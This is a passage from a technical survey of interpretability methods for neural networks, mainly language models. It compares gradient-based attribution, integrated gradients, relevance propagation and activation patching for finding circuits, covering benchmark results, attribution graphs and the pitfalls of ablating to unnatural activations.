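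Researchers often use these estimates to find a **circuit**, a small part of a model that is sufficient for some behaviour. They rank the components, keep the top ones, and replace the activations of all the others. *Faithfulness* is the share of the original behaviour that survives. It is 1 if the circuit reproduces the full model's average score and 0 if it does no better than a model with every component replaced. (Circuit researchers also use the word "completeness" for how little of the behaviour remains without the circuit, which has nothing to do with sums of credits.)

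On Pythia-70M, Jafari and colleagues found that relevance and integrated gradients gave about equally faithful circuits for subject-verb agreement. Arora, Wu and colleagues developed relevance patching at the same time and ran a similar test on Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). They used 300 sentence pairs for each of four sentence types to select the circuits, then evaluated them on 40 held-out pairs. Relevance beat integrated gradients in almost every setting, and about 200 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness.

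Unlike Jafari and colleagues, they also held the attention weights constant. They say that the half-rule conserves total credit from layer to layer. This holds for their tests with a zero reference, apart from any biases, but credit still leaks in their tests with sentence pairs because those tests use differences. The comparison may also underrate integrated gradients, because it used only ten points on the path, fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues recommend.

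Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, improve the estimates without any propagation rule. For a change δ in an activation a, the error of the gradient estimate is

½ δᵀHδ + a smaller remainder

where H contains the second derivatives of the output with respect to a. For example, if the output is a² and a goes from 1 to 3, the output rises by 8. The gradient predicts 4, and the second-order term supplies the other 4. One extra backward pass computes this term, and splitting the change into K steps reduces the bound on the remainder by a factor of K².

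Across three families of models, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the patched component's own activation function, and the two hardly correlated. Correcting with the local curvature alone gave errors above 750 percent. On Llama 3.1 8B, the five-step correction removed up to 82 percent of the error. Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients would take about 25 days of GPU time per task on models of this size. In one hard setting on a smaller model, their method was more accurate than integrated gradients and used less than a third of the computation.

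The high correlations in the table above suggest that some relevance rules don't share the weakness of the local corrections, even though they also work locally, one operation at a time. But a high correlation doesn't rule out a large percentage error, since an estimate that is always half the true effect has a correlation of 1 and an error of 50 percent.

### What the benchmark adds

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare methods on common terms. It evaluates circuits of many sizes and measures the area between the faithfulness curve and 1, so lower scores are better. The scores below are for methods that rank edges, the connections between components. The task, like the one in Jafari and colleagues' test, is to complete a sentence with the right person's name.

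| Method | GPT-2 Small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | too slow | too slow |
| Gradient estimate | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Integrated gradients, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Integrated gradients, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

*Beyond Patching* (2026) gives saturation as the reason for averaging gradients, since a single gradient underestimates an edge where the output is flat. Mueller and colleagues found that the version that varies the inputs did best on average across their measures. But in this measure, it was better than the single gradient in four of the 11 combinations of task and model, equal in four and worse in three. On the harder science questions, Llama scored 0.18 with the single gradient and 0.22 with the average.

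The winning method doesn't conserve credit inside the network. It averages the gradient at an edge as the input moves from one prompt to the other, then multiplies that average by the total change in the activation. Network g from the discussion of integrated gradients has the output ReLU(v₁ − v₂). Its hidden units v₁ and v₂ rise to 2 and 1, and the output's average derivatives with respect to them are ½ and −½. The credits are therefore 1 and −0.5, which sum to 0.5, although the output rises by 1. Conductance credits sum to the output's full change because conductance multiplies the gradient by the change in the activation at each point of the path before averaging.

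The version that varies activations works on one layer at a time. With enough steps, the credits of the units it varies together sum to the effect of patching those units together. But skip connections bypass most layers, so this total is not conserved from layer to layer.

All these methods estimate the effects of exact patching, yet on Qwen exact patching found much worse circuits than the estimates did. Mueller et al. used fewer examples for exact patching because it takes a long time to run. They also note that the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing many. You et al. had found something similar for single tokens. So credit that matches one-at-a-time interventions more closely isn't necessarily more useful for finding parts that work together.

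The benchmark also includes a model trained to contain a known circuit, so methods can be checked against that circuit without ablation. The score is the probability that an edge in the circuit ranks above an edge outside it, so guessing gives about 0.5. The activation version of integrated gradients scored 0.81, the single gradient 0.73 and exact patching 0.28. Having too few examples should pull a score towards 0.5, so it probably doesn't fully explain why exact patching scored so far below that.

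### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's attribution graphs (2025) make credits add up differently, by making the connections between features linear. The method replaces a model's MLPs with learned features that are easier to interpret, and fixes attention weights and normalization divisors at their values for one prompt. The credits on the edges then add up as they do in the linear network at the start.

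That sum follows from holding things constant, and it would be correct even for badly chosen features. The evidence for a graph comes from interventions, in which researchers change a group of features and check whether the model's answer changes as the graph predicts. Intervening on the original model can also change the attention weights, which are held fixed in the graph, so a failed prediction can reveal an influence that the graph leaves out. Arora and colleagues also note that learned features only approximate the original activations, and that the difference enters the graph as uninterpretable error terms.

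Researchers repeated one of Anthropic's case studies on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the model's own neurons instead of learned features. The task requires two steps, from a city to its state and from the state to its capital. They found small groups of neurons for the intermediate step, and changing their activity changed the model's answer. This supports the kind of mechanism Anthropic described, in a different model and with different units. It doesn't show that conserving credit was necessary to find the mechanism.

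The experiments above change the rules and the totals together, so they can't separate the two effects. Testing conservation itself would require changing the totals while keeping the proportions within each layer. For example, one could rescale each layer's gradient credits to the same total and compare them with relevance scores. The totals could matter for circuits, because the ranking mixes components from different depths. If each of 24 successive layers lost 10 percent of the credit, only 8 percent would reach the bottom, and early components would look unimportant.

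### Activations the network never meets

If credits and ablation disagree, the ablation may be misleading. Blacking out pixels or setting neurons to zero can put a network into a state that never occurred in training, and its output there may be a poor guide to how it normally works. Binder and colleagues concede that occlusion tests have this weakness and that each way of replacing a patch gives a different measurement. Their blurred patches keep the colours of the image and so disturb it less than random ones. Arora and colleagues replace activations with averages over a dataset in their main tests for a similar reason.

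Another remedy is to remove the highest-ranked pixels from the training images and train a new network on them, so that the network being tested has been trained on images with missing pixels. Sixt and colleagues cite a study that did this and found integrated gradients and guided backpropagation equally bad, both worse than removing random pixels. But the new network may rely on different features from the old one, so its accuracy doesn't measure what the old network depended on.

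Activation patching takes its replacement values from a real prompt, so they are values the component actually produces. Mueller and colleagues consider this an advantage over constants and noise. On GPT-2, the gradient estimate scored 0.03 with replacements from a second prompt and 0.29 with averages. But the evaluation also used replacements from a second prompt, which favoured the method that did the same.

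Patching one component leaves its neighbours at their values for the original prompt, so the result may be a combination that no text would produce, even if each value is realistic on its own. LRP-0 and z-plus, two rules for layer-wise relevance propagation, avoid such states because they use only activations from the unaltered run, but they assign different credits for that run. To choose between them by intervention, one can change the prompt and recompute every activation, which also avoids artificial combinations. This measures the effect of the changed words but can't isolate the contribution of a single hidden unit.
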